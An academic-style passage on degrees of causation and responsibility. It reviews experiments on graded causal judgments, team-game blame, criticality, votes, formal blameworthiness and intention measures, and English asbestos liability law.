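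Selection can also depend on how a cause contributes to its effect, and not only on whether it is unusual or forbidden. Frühstückl (2026), in *Interactive causes and causal selection*, uses cases from ecology to distinguish causes that enable a mechanism to operate from causes that modify its behaviour or its result. In a forest fire, oxygen allows the wood to burn, while wind changes how far the fire spreads. This difference can give scientists a reason to mention one cause and not another, whatever their probabilities. But it can't explain the preference for the six, because the six and the heads have the same function in the game.

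## Do people judge causes by degree, and does the formula predict their judgments?

An average rating can hide how individual people answered. In the game with Alex, the coin flip's average rating as a cause of the win was lower when the dice roll was hard. People who read about the hard roll may have seen the flip as a weaker cause, but the same averages could also come from everyone answering either 1 or 7 on the seven-point scale, with more people answering 1 when the roll was hard. A rating in the middle of the scale could mean either that the person thought the flip was a weak cause or that they weren't sure whether it was a cause.

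### Weak causes and unsure judges

In *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* (2022), Kevin O'Neill, Paul Henne and colleagues reanalysed ratings from four earlier studies and found that most people had answered as if causation were all or nothing, though there was some gradation. In a conference poster, *Are causal judgments graded?*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues describe three clusters of ratings, one at each end of the scale and one in between.

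The poster's main evidence is a statistical test for multiple peaks in the distribution of ratings, which was clearly positive in all four studies. Three of the studies used scales with only seven or nine points, and the gaps between points can produce a false positive. The fourth used a slider, so its result is stronger evidence. The poster also reports that rounding every rating to one of three values still accounts for 92–95% of the variation, but ratings spread evenly along the scale would reach about 89%.

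One of the four studies was *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, by Adam Morris and colleagues. They think there is no sharp divide between events that people call causes and events that they don't, but their participants' ratings formed clusters too. According to the poster, gradual effects appear in populations and not in individuals. When a cause becomes rarer, some people's ratings jump from one cluster to another, instead of everyone's rising a little.

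In the first experiment in the 2022 paper, people tended to give middling ratings when they weren't confident and ratings near the ends of the scale when they were. On its own, this result suggests that a middling rating expresses doubt.

The second experiment found that doubt alone could not explain people's ratings. Confidence accounted for some of the variation, but normality, the number of candidate causes and the way they combined also had effects that confidence did not explain. In the experiment's stories, as Illari and colleagues describe them, businesses dump waste and cause contamination. Sometimes one business's waste was enough to cause it, and sometimes it took waste from more than one. When there were more businesses, people rated each one as less of a cause but were no less confident. Some people were 100% confident that a business was a weak cause, while others weren't sure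 that a business was a cause but thought that if it was, it was a major one.

Baron and colleagues cite the 2022 paper to support the view that people use rating scales to report how strongly they believe that something was a cause. They rely on the first experiment, which linked middling ratings to low confidence. Illari and colleagues rely on the second experiment, which supports their reading. If people used the ratings only to express doubt, adding businesses should have lowered their confidence along with their ratings.

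Illari and colleagues also describe degrees of causality as fundamental to human cognition, which is a stronger claim than these data support. Most individual ratings were at or near the ends of the scale, so many people seem to judge causes by degree only some of the time.

Someone who favours the doubt explanation could still reply that confidence in an answer is different from confidence that something was a cause. A person who thinks there is a 60% chance that the business was a cause might mark 60 and be quite sure of that answer. This reply is harder to defend when a story leaves no facts in doubt. In *Measuring and Modeling Confidence in Human Causal Judgment* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2022), for example, Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes at a casino. Participants knew the chance of each draw, the rule for winning a dollar, both results and that Joe had won, so they could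 be unsure only about what "because" means.

The casino study recruited 3,020 people and kept 2,902 who reported paying attention. Each read six stories, in which the outcome needed both of two events or just one of them, and each event had a probability between 0.1 and 1. They used sliders from 0 to 1 to rate to what degree Joe won because he drew a green ball from the left box, and how confident they were in that answer. Across the different probabilities, average causal ratings ranged from about 0.60 to 0.75, while average confidence stayed between about 0.82 and 0.86. These averages don't show how many people were sure of a middling answer, but the poster reports that some people were sure of such an answer in a replication of one of the earlier studies.

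O'Neill and colleagues also explain why people tend to be less confident when they give middling ratings. They start from theories like Icard and colleagues', in which an event's causal strength is the proportion of imagined alternatives where it made a difference. The more the results vary across those alternatives, the less sure the person feels. If the strength is κ, the standard deviation of the results is √[κ(1 − κ)], which is highest when κ is 1/2.

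In the game that requires both a six and heads, Icard and colleagues' measure gives the six a strength of 11/12 and the heads 7/12. The standard deviations are 0.28 for the six and 0.49 for the heads, so people should be less sure about the heads. In the casino study, confidence did change slightly with the probabilities, and one of the models predicted how. So if people judged causal strength by degree, we would also expect the link that Baron and colleagues take as evidence of doubt.

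### When people know the probabilities

According to Illari and colleagues, participants in Barbara Spellman's *Crediting Causality* (1997) knew which events had occurred, how much each had changed the probability of the outcome, and what the outcome was. The participants gave higher ratings to events that had raised the probability more. Illari and colleagues conclude that graded ratings don't just reflect a lack of information.

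A sceptic could reply, as Baron and colleagues also point out, that participants try to make sense of whatever question they get. If an experimenter supplies probabilities and asks for a rating, a cooperative participant might use the probabilities without believing that causation has degrees. This would explain why ratings rise with probability, but not why the effect of an event's probability reverses when either event alone is enough for the outcome.

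Spellman's idea also has trouble explaining that reversal. O'Neill and colleagues express it as the probability of the outcome given the event, minus the outcome's overall probability. If the prize needs both a six and heads, the six scores 1/2 − 1/12 = 5/12 and the heads score 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12. If either is enough, both events score 1 − 7/12 = 5/12, but people tend to favour the more likely one as the cause. In the casino study, the measure predicted ratings when the outcome needed both events, but its correlation with ratings was about zero when either was enough. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the measure was not designed for this kind of test.

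### Sharing the result of a team game

Experiments on teams test Chockler and Halpern's formula more directly, because the experimenter can set how many players would have to do better or worse before a given player became pivotal. In their 2010 paper *Spreading the Blame*, Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado had each participant play in a team with three hypothetical players. Everyone estimated the number of triangles in a complex figure under time pressure. Participants then rated each player's responsibility for the team's result, including their own, from 0 to 10.

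Each participant played under one of three rules:

- The team won if the four players' errors added up to six or less.
- The team won if every player was within two of the right answer.
- The team won if at least one player got exactly the right answer.

Under the last rule, each successful player's degree of responsibility for a win is 1 divided by the number who succeeded. When every player has to be within two, each failing player's degree of responsibility for a loss is 1 divided by the number who failed. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, report that players got less credit and less blame the more changes were needed to make them pivotal. The formula also explained the ratings better than a simple but-for test, which gives no responsibility to anyone who wasn't pivotal.

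However, people also cared about how far off a player was. When every player had to be within two of the right answer, a player who was off by four got more blame than one who was off by three. The formula doesn't distinguish them if it counts players, because both failed. Yaacov and colleagues' distance-weighted degree gives the larger error a lower degree, which is the opposite of how people assigned blame. If one player alone fails, an error of three is one point from success and has degree 1/2, while an error of four is two points away and has degree 1/3.

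The triangle game also couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that people divide a fixed amount of blame equally among everyone who failed. If two players failed, each would get half the blame, and if three failed, each would get a third, exactly as the formula predicts. So in 2012, Ro'i Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado designed games in which the players had different roles.

In these games, each player had to click a certain number of times on a dot that moved after every click. Participants practised the task and then judged losing teams made up of other people. In one challenge, the team won if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded. In the other, it won if D succeeded and either C or both A and B did too. The table shows A's degree of responsibility for the loss when A failed.

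| Who succeeded | Team needs C, D, and A or B | Team needs D, and C or both A and B | Equal division of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| only B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| only C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

In the first challenge, B can replace A, so B's success takes A further from being pivotal. To make A pivotal, we would have to make B fail as well as make C and D succeed. C can't replace A, so C's success brings A closer to being pivotal. In the second challenge, B and C swap roles.

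People's ratings followed the formula. People always blamed A less when a player who could replace A had succeeded than when a player who needed A's help had. Dividing blame equally among the players who failed can't explain this difference, since three players failed in each case.

The result doesn't settle which definition of causation the formula should use. Under Halpern's modified definition, A's degree is 0 instead of 1/4 when a replacement for A has succeeded. In the first challenge, once B has succeeded, C and D are enough to turn the loss into a win, so A's failure is not part of any cause of the loss. Both versions of the formula predict less blame for A in that case, so only the size of the ratings could show whether people think A's failure contributed nothing.

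One result didn't fit the formula under either definition. When all four players failed in the first challenge, people blamed C and D more than A and B, even though everyone had degree 1/3. Zultan and colleagues explained this by counting the shortest ways to make each player pivotal. A has one, in which C and D succeed. C has two, because D could succeed along with either A or B. In their revised model, a player has more responsibility if there are more ways to make that player pivotal. This resembles Braham and van Hees's idea of counting the sets to which an act belongs, but the revised model also includes the number of changes each way requires.

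### Why people also consider how critical someone was

Neither the original formula nor the revised one distinguishes between people who were all pivotal. Lagnado and colleagues illustrate the problem with the bystander effect. Suppose someone is attacked and any one onlooker could stop the attack, but nobody does. Each onlooker has degree of responsibility 1, whether there is one onlooker or ten, because each could have prevented the harm alone. Yet people feel less responsible when others could also have helped.

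Lagnado and colleagues therefore add criticality, which is how important a person seems for the outcome before anyone acts. A lone onlooker is highly critical, while one of ten onlookers is much less so. If nobody helps, every onlooker is pivotal in both cases.

One measure of criticality, from Amnon Rapoport's 1987 work on public goods, is the probability that a person's contribution will make the difference. Suppose that each of four players has an even chance of success. If one success is enough, A will make the difference only if the other three fail, which has probability 1/8. If the team needs everyone, A will make the difference only if the other three succeed, which also has probability 1/8. On this measure, A is equally critical in both games, although intuitively A is more critical when the team can't win without A.

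Lagnado and colleagues propose a simpler rule. A player whose success is necessary has criticality 1, and players who can replace one another share a criticality of 1 equally. In the challenge that needs C, D, and either A or B, C and D each have criticality 1, and A and B each have 1/2. The rule also explains why people blamed C and D more when everyone failed.

They mention another version that can handle players with different chances of success:

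criticality = 1 − P(win | the player fails) / P(win | the player succeeds)

This is the same calculation as the probability of necessity from two rates, (r₁ − r₀)/r₁. Here it applies before anyone has played, so it measures how much the team's chances depend on the player, not whether the player made the difference in the end.

To test these ideas, Lagnado and colleagues recruited 40 people online. Participants first rated how critical player A was in teams of two or four with different rules. The simple rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings, compared with 0.62 for Rapoport's measure. Participants then saw results from nine sets of four games and rated how responsible A was for the team's result on a slider from "not at all" to "very much".

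When everyone gets the same result, a team of four shows why both quantities matter:

| Result | What the team needs | A's criticality | A's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed | one success | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All succeed | four successes | 1 | 1 |
| All fail | one success | 1/4 | 1 |
| All fail | four successes | 1 | 1/4 |

People gave A more responsibility when the team needed everyone to succeed, whether the team won or lost. Both quantities predict this for the wins, but their predictions conflict for the losses, where degree of responsibility predicts the opposite of what people judged. A player whose success alone would have saved the team got less blame than one who would have needed three others to succeed too.

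Other sets of games held one quantity fixed and varied the other. The average ratings below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What varied | A's criticality | A's degree of responsibility | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/3 | 48 |
| | 1 | 1/2 | 58 |
| | 1 | 1 | 82 |
| | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Criticality | 1/2 | 1/3 | 31 |
| | 1 | 1/3 | 54 |
| Criticality | 1/3 | 1/2 | 25 |
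| | 1 | 1/2 | 66 |

People therefore took both into account. They also gave substantial responsibility to players who were two changes away from being pivotal, which a plain but-for test can't explain.

The ratings also allow a rough check of the formula's shape. If we average the two games in which A was pivotal, the rating falls by about 28 points from no changes to one, and by another 10 from one to two. The formula 1/(k + 1) predicts that the first fall will be three times the second, while Halpern's alternative, 1/2^k, predicts that it will be twice the second. The data are closer to 1/(k + 1), but with only 40 participants, whose ratings varied widely, they can't rule out the alternative.

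The combined model is a weighted average plus a constant:

responsibility = a + w × criticality + (1 − w) × pivotality

Pivotality here is Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. For the teams that failed, w has to be above 1/2 to match people's ratings. For example, if w is 0.6, then before we add the term a, A gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.70 when the team needed everyone to succeed, and 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55 when one success was enough.

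| Model | Correlation with ratings | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality alone | 0.67 | 22.4 |
| But-for test alone | 0.74 | 36.1 |
| Degree of responsibility alone | 0.77 | 19.6 |
| Criticality and but-for test | 0.89 | 13.9 |
| Criticality and degree of responsibility | 0.90 | 10.8 |

Adding criticality helped, and the improvement wasn't just due to a combined model's greater freedom to fit the data. A model that combined the but-for test with degree of responsibility had the same freedom but reached a correlation of only 0.74.

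The evidence for the formula itself is weaker. Once the model includes criticality, replacing degree of responsibility with a plain but-for test lowers the correlation by only 0.01. The two measures correlated at 0.97 across the games in this experiment, so it could hardly distinguish them. Better evidence for counting changes comes from the games that kept criticality fixed and Zultan and colleagues' finding that A's blame depended on which teammate had succeeded.

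### Votes that nobody expected

Chockler and Halpern introduced their measure with elections, and *Responsibility Judgments in Voting Scenarios* (2015), by Gerstenberg, Halpern and Joshua Tenenbaum, also tested it on votes. Participants judged how responsible a committee member was for the result of a vote. The scenarios varied in the size of the committee, the members' parties, the number of votes needed, which party supported the policy and how everyone voted. Participants gave members more responsibility the closer their vote was to being pivotal, as the formula predicts.

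People also assigned more responsibility for unexpected votes, such as a vote for a policy that the member's own party opposed. Suppose a policy passes by one vote, with support from its own party and one member of the other. Each supporter is pivotal and has degree 1, but people hold the member who crossed party lines more responsible. The formula misses this difference because it doesn't consider how each member was expected to vote.

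In 2021, Antonia Langenhoff and colleagues, again including Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum, offered an explanation in *Predicting Responsibility Judgments from Dispositional Inferences and Causal Attributions*. They proposed that people consider both what a vote did and what it reveals about the voter. We can infer little about a voter from a vote along party lines, but a vote against the party suggests strong personal reasons.

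To test this, they asked some participants how surprising a vote was and how important it was to the result. These answers predicted how much responsibility other participants assigned to the voter. When the policies had moral significance, importance mattered more for judgments of responsibility, and surprise mattered more for judgments of how wrong the vote was.

Expectation in these studies differs from criticality. Two committee members may be equally critical before a vote because they have one vote each, even if we can predict only one of their votes. Expectation also involves more than the general preference for unusual causes. On Langenhoff and colleagues' account, surprise matters because of what it reveals about a person, so the account wouldn't apply to a surprising roll of a die.

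### Credit for success and blame for failure

Chockler and Halpern's formula treats success and failure symmetrically. When four players all succeed but one success was enough, each has the same degree of responsibility as when all four fail and the team needed everyone to succeed. People judge the two cases differently. They give each of the four successful players relatively little credit, but they blame each of the four who failed more than they blame players who failed when one success would have been enough.

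Criticality accounts for this difference because it concerns what a team needs to win. The most critical players have the highest degree of responsibility when everyone succeeds and the lowest when everyone fails. The triangle game didn't reveal this conflict because each participant played under only one rule, and the comparisons that supported the formula were between results under the same rule.

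In *Making a Positive Difference* (2023), Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan looked more closely at how people judge a player's criticality. They varied the rule for winning and the players' abilities, and compared several models of these judgments. The best model treated criticality as the credit that a player could expect to receive. People seemed to think about how the player could help the team succeed, and to ignore how the team could fail.

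Suppose a team has two players, A and B, with equal chances of success. If one success is enough, the team can win in three ways. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, A's degree of responsibility is 1 if only A succeeds, 1/2 if both do and 0 if only B does, which averages to 1/2. If the team needs both players to succeed, it can win in only one way, and A's degree is 1. The simple rule for criticality gives the same values.

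Averaging over the ways to lose would reverse the two values. A's average degree would be 1 when one success is enough, because the team loses only if both players fail, and 1/2 when the team needs both players to succeed. People judge A's criticality differently under the two rules because they think about winning. If they gave wins and losses equal attention, A would seem equally critical under either rule.

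This also suggests that degree of responsibility could still help explain blame even where it fails to predict it. People may apply something like it twice, once when they imagine how the team might win and again when they see what happened.

### How far the results extend beyond games

In the dot-clicking games, players acted independently and shared a goal, and participants could see the rule connecting each player's performance to the team's result. Lagnado and colleagues contrast this with a real case in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them after a five-hour siege in London. Each of the three wounds would have been fatal. The formula assigns each marksman's shot 1/3 responsibility for the death, and the barrister's aiming of the gun a responsibility of 1, because nobody would have fired otherwise.

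But much of the disagreement at the inquest was about what would have happened if the police had acted differently, which a game's rules would settle. The police hadn't let the barrister's wife speak to him, and his family and friends argued that she might have calmed him down. The jury criticised how the police handled the siege but decided their mistakes hadn't contributed to the death. People who disagree about this would assign different degrees even if they used the same formula. The case also involved a chain of command, which the team games left out.

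Another limitation is that average ratings in the team games hide disagreement, as they do in studies of single causes. When A was critical but two changes away from being pivotal, the average rating was 48 and the standard deviation was about 34. Ratings spread evenly along the whole slider would have a standard deviation of about 29, so many people must have answered far from 48, and we can't assume that a typical person thought A was about half responsible. But the same participants rated all the games, so we can be fairly confident that changing a player's role moved their ratings.

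Participants also had little choice but to compare the games, because they saw four side by side, each with its own slider, and had to rate the same player in all of them. This design is a good way to find out which differences people consider relevant, but it can't show whether they would have thought in degrees without a scale.

The wording of the question matters too. Illari and colleagues cite the team experiments as evidence that people judge causal contribution by degree, but the 2013 experiment asked how responsible player A was. Someone could think every player who failed was equally a cause of the loss and still hold some of them more responsible than others. The waste-dumping and casino studies are better evidence about causal judgments because they asked about causes. But these studies show only how people judge causes, and people could be wrong to think causation has degrees.

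Adding up people's ratings of individual events also doesn't show how they judge the events as a group. *Plural Causes*, a 2026 study, asked participants to rate single events and pairs of events in a game with urns. If people combined their ratings of the two events in a pair, the pair with low and intermediate probabilities should have scored the same as the pair with intermediate and high probabilities. The scores differed, as expected if people imagine what would have happened without the pair as a whole.

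## How far do moral and legal blame follow causal degree?

The players in the team games failed at tasks, but none of them did anything wrong. Judging wrongdoing takes more than counting changes. Chockler and Halpern have no doubt that President Truman was partly responsible, and partly to blame, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But they say that to decide whether dropping the atom bombs was morally reprehensible, we must also consider what else he could have done and what would have happened if he had. They deliberately left alternatives and intentions out of both their measures, so a high score on both does not settle whether an act was morally wrong.

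### What else the agent could have done

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner bring in the alternatives with a measure they call degree of blameworthiness. Suppose that an agent does a, could have done a′ instead, and φ is a bad outcome. The first step is a subtraction like Sprenger's, with probabilities from an epistemic state:

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, P(φ if the agent does a) − P(φ if the agent does a′))

The second step reduces the result if the alternative would have cost the agent more. With c for an action's expected cost and N for some number larger than the cost of any available action:

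blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ(a, a′, φ) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

The degree of blameworthiness of a is the highest value that any alternative gives.

In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. He did nothing, and Tom died. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him. Suppose that doing nothing has a cost of 0 and dying has a cost of 90. If N is 100, Bob's degree of blame is 1 × (100 − 90)/100 = 0.1, but if N is 1,000, it is 0.91. A larger N makes costs matter less, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective. The formula can therefore take Bob's excuse into account, but it doesn't determine how much the excuse should reduce his blame.

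A better alternative matters only if it would have made this particular outcome less likely. Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it would lower the sixth person's probability of death to 0.2, but the other five would still die. Leaving costs aside, a person who doesn't pull the lever has degree 0 for the first five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

Unlike degree of blame, blameworthiness doesn't use actual causation. To calculate a degree of blame, we must decide whether the action would be a cause in each situation the agent thought possible. For blameworthiness, we need only the probability of the outcome under each action. Suppose that two marksmen fire at a prisoner, that either bullet would kill him, and that each man is certain the other will hit at the same moment. Each man has degree of blame 1/2, because his shot becomes pivotal after one change, but blameworthiness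 0, because he believes the prisoner will die whatever he does.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think moral responsibility involves causation, blameworthiness and intention, though they give no formula for combining the three. They cite a 2008 study by Fiery Cushman, in which people judged how wrong an act was mostly by the agent's state of mind, but when deciding on punishment also considered what the act had caused.

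### What the agent was trying to do

The trolley problem shows why degrees of blameworthiness alone aren't enough to judge a choice. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. If the bystander pulls the lever, his degree of blameworthiness for the one death is 1, because the man would otherwise have lived. If he doesn't, his degree for the five deaths is also 1, assuming he loses nothing by pulling the lever. The formula deals with one outcome at a time, so he can't use it alone to choose between them. Judging Truman's case also requires comparing the deaths the bombs caused with those that another course would have caused.

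Intention separates the deaths that the bystander aims at from those he merely accepts. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent who had a choice performed an action intentionally if no other option had a higher expected utility for that agent. To test whether the agent also intended an outcome, we suppose it will happen whatever the agent does. If some other action would then be at least as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome.

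If each death has a utility of −1 for the bystander, pulling the lever gives −1 and not pulling it gives −5, so he pulls it.

- If the man on the side track were going to die anyway, pulling the lever would still give −1, but not pulling it would give −6. The bystander would still pull it, so he does not intend the man's death.
- If the five were going to survive anyway, pulling the lever would give −1 and not pulling it would give 0. He would leave it alone, so he does intend to save the five.

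Sometimes we have to fix several outcomes at once. In another of their examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be reason enough. He would still plant it if only one of them were going to die anyway, but not if both were. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, when fixed, removes his reason to act, and counts every outcome in that set as intended.

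The test becomes less reliable in a variant called the loop, where the side track rejoins the main one and the trolley will stop only if it hits the man. People usually think pulling the lever is less permissible here. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the bystander intends the hit but not the death. If it has only a variable for the death, he intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model suits someone who can't imagine the man surviving the collision. But a surgeon who removed a healthy patient's heart to save somebody else could use separate variables as an excuse, saying she intended only the removal. The choice of variables affects intention at least as much as it affects degree of responsibility.

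### Must the agent have caused the harm?

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, makes actual causation a requirement again. He wrote his definition for AI systems, because people are handing over more and more decisions with an ethical side to them. An agent who does a is responsible for an outcome if two conditions hold:

- The action was an actual cause of the outcome.
- The agent believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left its probability the same but made it less likely that the agent's own action would cause it.

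Beckers departs from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner in the second half of the second condition. If each member of a highly trained firing squad of ten is certain that the others will kill the victim, no member can change the probability of death, so each has blameworthiness 0. If responsibility required a positive degree of blameworthiness, nobody would be responsible for the death, which Beckers finds unacceptable. On his definition, a member whose shot kills is responsible, because the member could have avoided being a cause by refusing to shoot, without making the death any more likely.

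Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a verdict of the kind that Beckers rejects. In an example based on one by Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Jones was certain of this, his blameworthiness is 0, although he intended and caused the death. They find this reasonable and compare Jones to a man who votes for a candidate whom the army is certain to install anyway. They add that nobody can be certain of such a thing. But the comparison does little to support the verdict, since voting for the candidate would be permissible even without the army, and poisoning someone would not. A little doubt also raises blameworthiness only slightly. If each member of the firing squad thinks there is one chance in a hundred that the victim will live unless he shoots, each has a degree of blameworthiness of 0.01.

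Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner see a difficulty when many people act together. If every fisherman in a fleet expects all the others to overfish, each one's degree of blameworthiness may be far below an equal share. They suggest first treating the fleet as a single agent, whose degree is close to 1 because the fishermen together could have saved the stock. Chockler and Halpern's measures would then be used to divide this among the members. By those measures, each member of a ten-person firing squad would get 1/10 if all the bullets hit at once and any one was enough to kill.

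Beckers turns his own definition into a degree for agents who meet both conditions:

d = [P(o if a) − P(o if a″)] + α × max(0, P(a causes o) − P(a″ causes o))

Here o is the outcome, and a″ is the agent's best alternative. To find a″, we take the actions that make o least likely and choose the one least likely to cause o. The weight α determines how much it matters to avoid being a cause, and Beckers doesn't propose a value for α.

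If all ten bullets hit at once, the first part is 0 and the second is α × 1, so each member's degree is α. Each degree would be the same with two shooters or a hundred. A lone killer who is sure of succeeding has a degree of 1 + α, so a degree can exceed 1.

Beckers gives priority to the first part because of an example with a bomb. If an assassin turns on his switch, the bomb is certain to explode. If he leaves it off, the bomb will still explode with probability 0.6, because a second assassin may turn on another switch. Because of the wiring, turning his switch on causes the explosion only if the other switch is off, which has probability 0.4, while leaving it off counts as a cause if the other switch is on, which has probability 0.6. An assassin who only wanted to avoid causing the explosion would therefore turn his switch on, making the explosion certain. Braham and van Hees, whose account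 of moral responsibility Beckers revises, ask only whether the agent could have made his action less likely to be a cause, so on their account an assassin who turns on his switch is not responsible. Beckers's formula gives him a degree of responsibility of 0.4.

The degree also depends on what agents expect of each other. Suppose one assassin shoots nine times in ten and another only one time in ten, and both know this. This time both shoot, and their bullets hit at once. If either bullet is enough to kill, the reliable assassin's degree is 0.9 + α and the unreliable one's is 0.1 + α, because only the reliable one had reason to think the victim might otherwise live. If both bullets are needed, the order reverses, and the reliable assassin gets 0.1 + 0.1α while the other gets 0.9 + 0.9α. Beckers points out that people's judgments reversed in the same way in a 2021 study by Lara Kirfel and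 David Lagnado. Still, it is odd that a killer can lower his degree by working with a reliable partner, and α only limits how far it can fall.

If blame requires causation, the definition of causation we choose affects who can be blamed. Beckers discusses an example from Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang leader orders the others to join him in a murder, and they all shoot at once. Any one bullet would have been enough to kill the victim. Under Halpern's modified definition, only the leader is a cause, because nobody would have fired without him. The death does not depend on any one follower's shot, even when we hold other shots fixed. A follower's degree of responsibility is therefore 0, a result that Rosenberg and Glymour call morally intolerable. Under the original definition, it is 1/2.

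Beckers uses a version of the NESS test instead. A cause must be connected to the outcome by a chain in which each link is a necessary element of a sufficient set for the next. There must also be an alternative action that would not have led to the outcome along that chain or any part of it. By this test, the followers' shots are causes. But the shot of an assassin who misses because the victim has already fallen is not a cause, so his degree is 0 however hard he tried. Beckers still calls the act blameworthy, so we also need a measure like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

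### When agents respond to one another

People often act one after another and adjust to what others have done. Stelios Triantafyllou and colleagues study such cases in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. The process in the title is a standard model in which several agents, each with limited information, act together at every step in a series.

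In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote into his client's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the client dies. Under the modified definition, the bodyguard's choice of the water is a cause of the death, because if we hold the poisoning of the wine fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the client. But the assassin poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water, so the bodyguard could not have saved the client by choosing differently.

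Triantafyllou and colleagues start instead from a smallest set of actions that would have had to change for the outcome to be different. An action in this set belongs to the cause if the agent would still have had the same information when choosing it, and otherwise to the contingency. Changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the client, so the bodyguard's action is not in the set and he is not a cause.

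Chockler and Halpern's approach can make a more determined killer less responsible. In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. He poisons it at the first and does nothing at the second. If he would never have used the second chance, the first poisoning has degree 1. If he would have used it had he not already poisoned the water, the degree is only 1/2, because we also have to hold fixed that he did nothing the second time.

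To avoid this, Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own actions out of the count when they belong to the contingency. For each cause, an agent's score is:

m / (size of the cause + size of the contingency − w)

Here m is the number of the agent's actions in the cause and w is the number in the contingency. The assassin scores 1/(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 in both versions. The agent's degree of responsibility is a weighted average of these scores over all the causes, not just the highest score, so it depends on how many causes the agent was involved in.

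This seems right for a person's own backup plan. Suzy should not be less responsible for the broken bottle because she had a second rock ready in case she didn't throw the first. But someone else's backup still lowers the score, so her degree is 1/2 when Billy has the second rock. In simulations of a card game, the new definition of causation changed the players' degrees by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the scoring method.

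### What Suzy owes for the bottle

Courts often assign liability without using degrees of responsibility. Suppose the bottle belongs to Ned and is worth $100, and Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so each child has degree of responsibility 1/2. Chockler and Halpern ask whether each should therefore pay $50. Under American tort law, the answer is generally no. A wrongdoer is no less responsible when someone else's wrong was also a cause, and under joint and several liability Ned can recover the whole $100 from either child, so Suzy pays all of it if Billy has no money.

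Ned can't collect twice, and a defendant who has paid the whole sum can usually claim a contribution from the other wrongdoers. Joint and several liability determines how much a victim may recover from each wrongdoer without using degrees, but courts can still use degrees to decide how the wrongdoers should share the cost.

Under apportionment, by contrast, a defendant owes the victim only a share of the damages. The shares can depend on fault, meaning how far each person fell short of proper conduct, or on how much each person contributed to the harm or to the risk of it. These two methods can give different results. For the worker who smoked and breathed asbestos, treating the asbestos exposure as more blameworthy than the smoking raised its share from about 46% to more than 56%.

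### Paying for a share of the risk

English courts tried both rules within a few years in cases about mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Many victims had worked for several employers who wrongly exposed them, and nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the cancer. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, allowed such victims to sue. Each employer could be liable for 100% of the damages, according to the law firm CMS in *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims*.

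Four years later, in *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords considered whether an employer in this position has caused the disease or only the risk of it. Under the ordinary rule, every employer that causes the disease is liable for all of it. The judges decided by four to one that each employer had caused only the risk and was liable for its own part of the total risk. Business Insurance's *Law changes Asbestos liability in the UK* (2007) reports that the shares would depend on how long each employer had exposed the worker.

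Suppose a woman worked for one employer for fifteen years and another for five, with similar exposure at each, and her damages are £200,000. Under *Fairchild*, she could recover the whole sum from either. Under *Barker*, she could recover £150,000 from the first and £50,000 from the second, so if the first had gone out of business without insurance, she would get only £50,000.

The 75% and 25% may be probabilities rather than degrees of causation. Business Insurance notes that a single fibre can cause mesothelioma. If one fibre did cause hers, one employer caused the whole disease and the other caused none of it, and 75% is the probability that it was the first. It is then the same kind of number as the 1/3 for Joe's insecticide. Kramer's (2006) message to a lawyers' discussion list, *Barker v Corus*, explains how Lord Hoffmann avoided this problem. He treated the risk as the harm, as long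 as the disease followed. A risk can be divided even if a disease can't, so each employer caused part of the harm. Lord Rodger, the one judge who opposed apportionment, said that this was inconsistent with *Fairchild*.

Parliament reversed the result within months through section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006. As the UK Supreme Court set out in *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, anyone who wrongly exposes a victim to a significant quantity of asbestos dust, and so materially increases the risk of mesothelioma, is jointly and severally liable for the disease. Law Gazette's *Negligence* describes the two appeals the court heard together, each involving just one employer and a small exposure.

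The employer in *Sienkiewicz* contributed only about 15% of the total risk. Apportioning damages by risk would have made it pay 15% of them, but it had to pay the full amount. English law uses a threshold for mesothelioma: a victim can recover full damages from any employer that materially increased the risk, whatever the size of its contribution, and nothing from an employer that did not.

### Kaiserman's case for partial liability

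Kaiserman argues in *Partial Liability* (2017) that the law should use degrees of causation much more widely, and that a defendant should be liable for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing it. He bases this on corrective justice, the idea that tort law exists to make wrongdoers put right what their wrongs have done. A defendant who pays for the whole loss when other causes also contributed is putting right more than their own wrong has done.

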